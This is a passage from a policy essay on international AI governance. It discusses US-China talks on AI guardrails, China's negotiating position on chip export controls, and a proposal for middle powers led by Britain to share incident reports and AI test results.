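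Yet the same administration has talked to China about limits. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had discussed working together on guardrails. When asked which ones, he said "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* still thought the two governments' first steps towards institutions to deal with shared vulnerabilities were among the summit's most important results. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents.

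The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

These statements can be reconciled. Trump objects to institutions that would give other countries a say over American companies, but he seems willing to bargain directly with China, the one country whose laboratories compete with them. The missile treaties came from that kind of bargaining. An agreement between the United States and China might make the world safer without giving Britain any role.

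Burnham appears to have noticed the opening. He told MPs that he was using "President Trump's phrase" when he spoke of guardrails, "because then we are all talking the same language". This is clever, but two leaders can use the same word and mean very different things by it. The American position could also change. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that wants other countries to follow its lead on AI but is divided at home.

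### What Beijing wants

China sounds more enthusiastic. The day after the 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai, Xi said that governing AI should be a global effort, according to *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026). This supports the Compact's principle of human control. He also criticised countries that "overstretch" the idea of national security, referring mainly to American limits on selling technology to China, which suggests that China might ask for those limits to be eased in return for its support.

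Negotiations over an agency that tracked advanced chips would centre on US controls on exporting them to China. China could reasonably refuse to report every advanced chip it owns to a body whose members were trying to stop it from buying more. The United States could just as reasonably refuse to relax its controls until inspectors had seen where the existing chips were. The nuclear bargain gave countries access to technology if they accepted inspection. A similar bargain on AI would require the United States to allow the sale of advanced chips to China, which it currently regards as dangerous.

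China has not publicly offered to let foreigners inspect its laboratories. While the United States refuses to take part, China can therefore support global governance without giving up much. Proposing something small and specific, such as a common form for reporting incidents, would be the best way to find out whether China is serious. If Chinese officials helped to write the form and Chinese companies then used it, that would be much better evidence of commitment than a speech.

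### Starting without the leading states

If either power refuses to join, Britain could begin with **middle powers**, countries that are rich and technically capable but have few frontier developers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that they increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. The risk of suddenly losing access to a model gives them a good reason to find allies. Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that the Trump administration's decision to cut off access to Anthropic's model Fable caused "a major panic" among people outside the United States who think about AI.

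Such countries already have some joint work to build on. Bennett School (2026) reports on a study of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, and argues that Western governments have overlooked how much countries outside the contest between America and China are already building together. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes how the G20's leaders adopted a declaration that covered AI at their 2025 Johannesburg summit, although the United States took no part. Burnham could in theory seek a declaration without the United States in Manchester. But the Johannesburg text linked AI mainly to development and equality, and did not need American laboratories to do anything.

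Middle powers can also bargain with access to their markets. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 760 million people between them, many of them well off. Britain alone may be too small to make a developer change how it works, but few companies would give up all six markets. Their governments could agree that a developer must report serious incidents to any one of them, which would share the report with the others. They could also accept each other's test results, so that a company would not need six sets of tests. Members of the Institute's international network have already run tests together.

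The cost would be modest. If the agency had the same budget as the IAEA spends on inspections, about $150 million a year, and 30 countries split it equally, each would pay about $5 million. Recruiting good testers would be harder than raising the money, and many of the 30 countries would probably depend on British staff at first.

Countries have begun arms agreements without the great powers before. In 1997 Canada and other middle powers led 122 countries to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the ban still made the mines much less respectable, and production and trade fell sharply. More recently, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. Such a ban is hard to maintain when a country outside it threatens its members.

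Countries that gave up landmines removed them from their own stores, but most middle powers have no frontier models to give up. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that it isn't clear on what terms Britain will have access to the models that American and Chinese companies develop. Inspectors from a middle-power agency could visit Google DeepMind in London and Mistral, a smaller developer, in Paris, but they could not enter the laboratories of OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. They would therefore miss most of the training runs and internal experiments that worry people.

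This objection is close to decisive against an agency whose purpose is to inspect laboratories. Inspecting only the countries that pose little danger would give false comfort, and might put developers in those countries at a disadvantage. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book about Google DeepMind, argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe will have to follow the American lead, and he is probably right about limits on training.

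The objection is much weaker against an organisation that shares tests and incident reports. Its members would deal with products on sale in their own countries and attacks on their own computers, so they would not need to enter a laboratory in California. They could also buy equipment together. Europe and Japan supply machines and materials that chipmakers cannot easily replace, and could in principle refuse to sell them to a country that rejected inspections. They are unlikely to try this except in an emergency, because the United States would retaliate and the shortage of chips would hurt the middle powers' own companies.

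An emergency might also change the great powers' minds. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when doing nothing has become too damaging, and recommends ways to prepare for one. Diplomats could write the Chernobyl convention in five months because the IAEA already had a staff, a building and members who knew one another. Waiting for a disaster as a negotiating strategy would still be reckless, because the first one might be irreparable.

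A small organisation of middle powers could give the United States and China an existing body to join, so it should avoid rules that would keep them out. If it required every member to accept inspections from the first day, the United States would refuse and China would have an excuse to do the same. It could instead ask members only to appoint a national authority and report incidents to it, which would allow both countries to join without letting foreign inspectors into their laboratories. Britain would also have to appoint an authority, with the legal power to demand those reports.

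Britain's record may make other countries cautious. In February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. British officials thought the statement lacked practical detail on global governance. Computer Weekly quotes Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, who criticised it for offering no tools to hold technology companies accountable. Other governments can fairly ask whether the Manchester Compact has enough practical detail on global governance.
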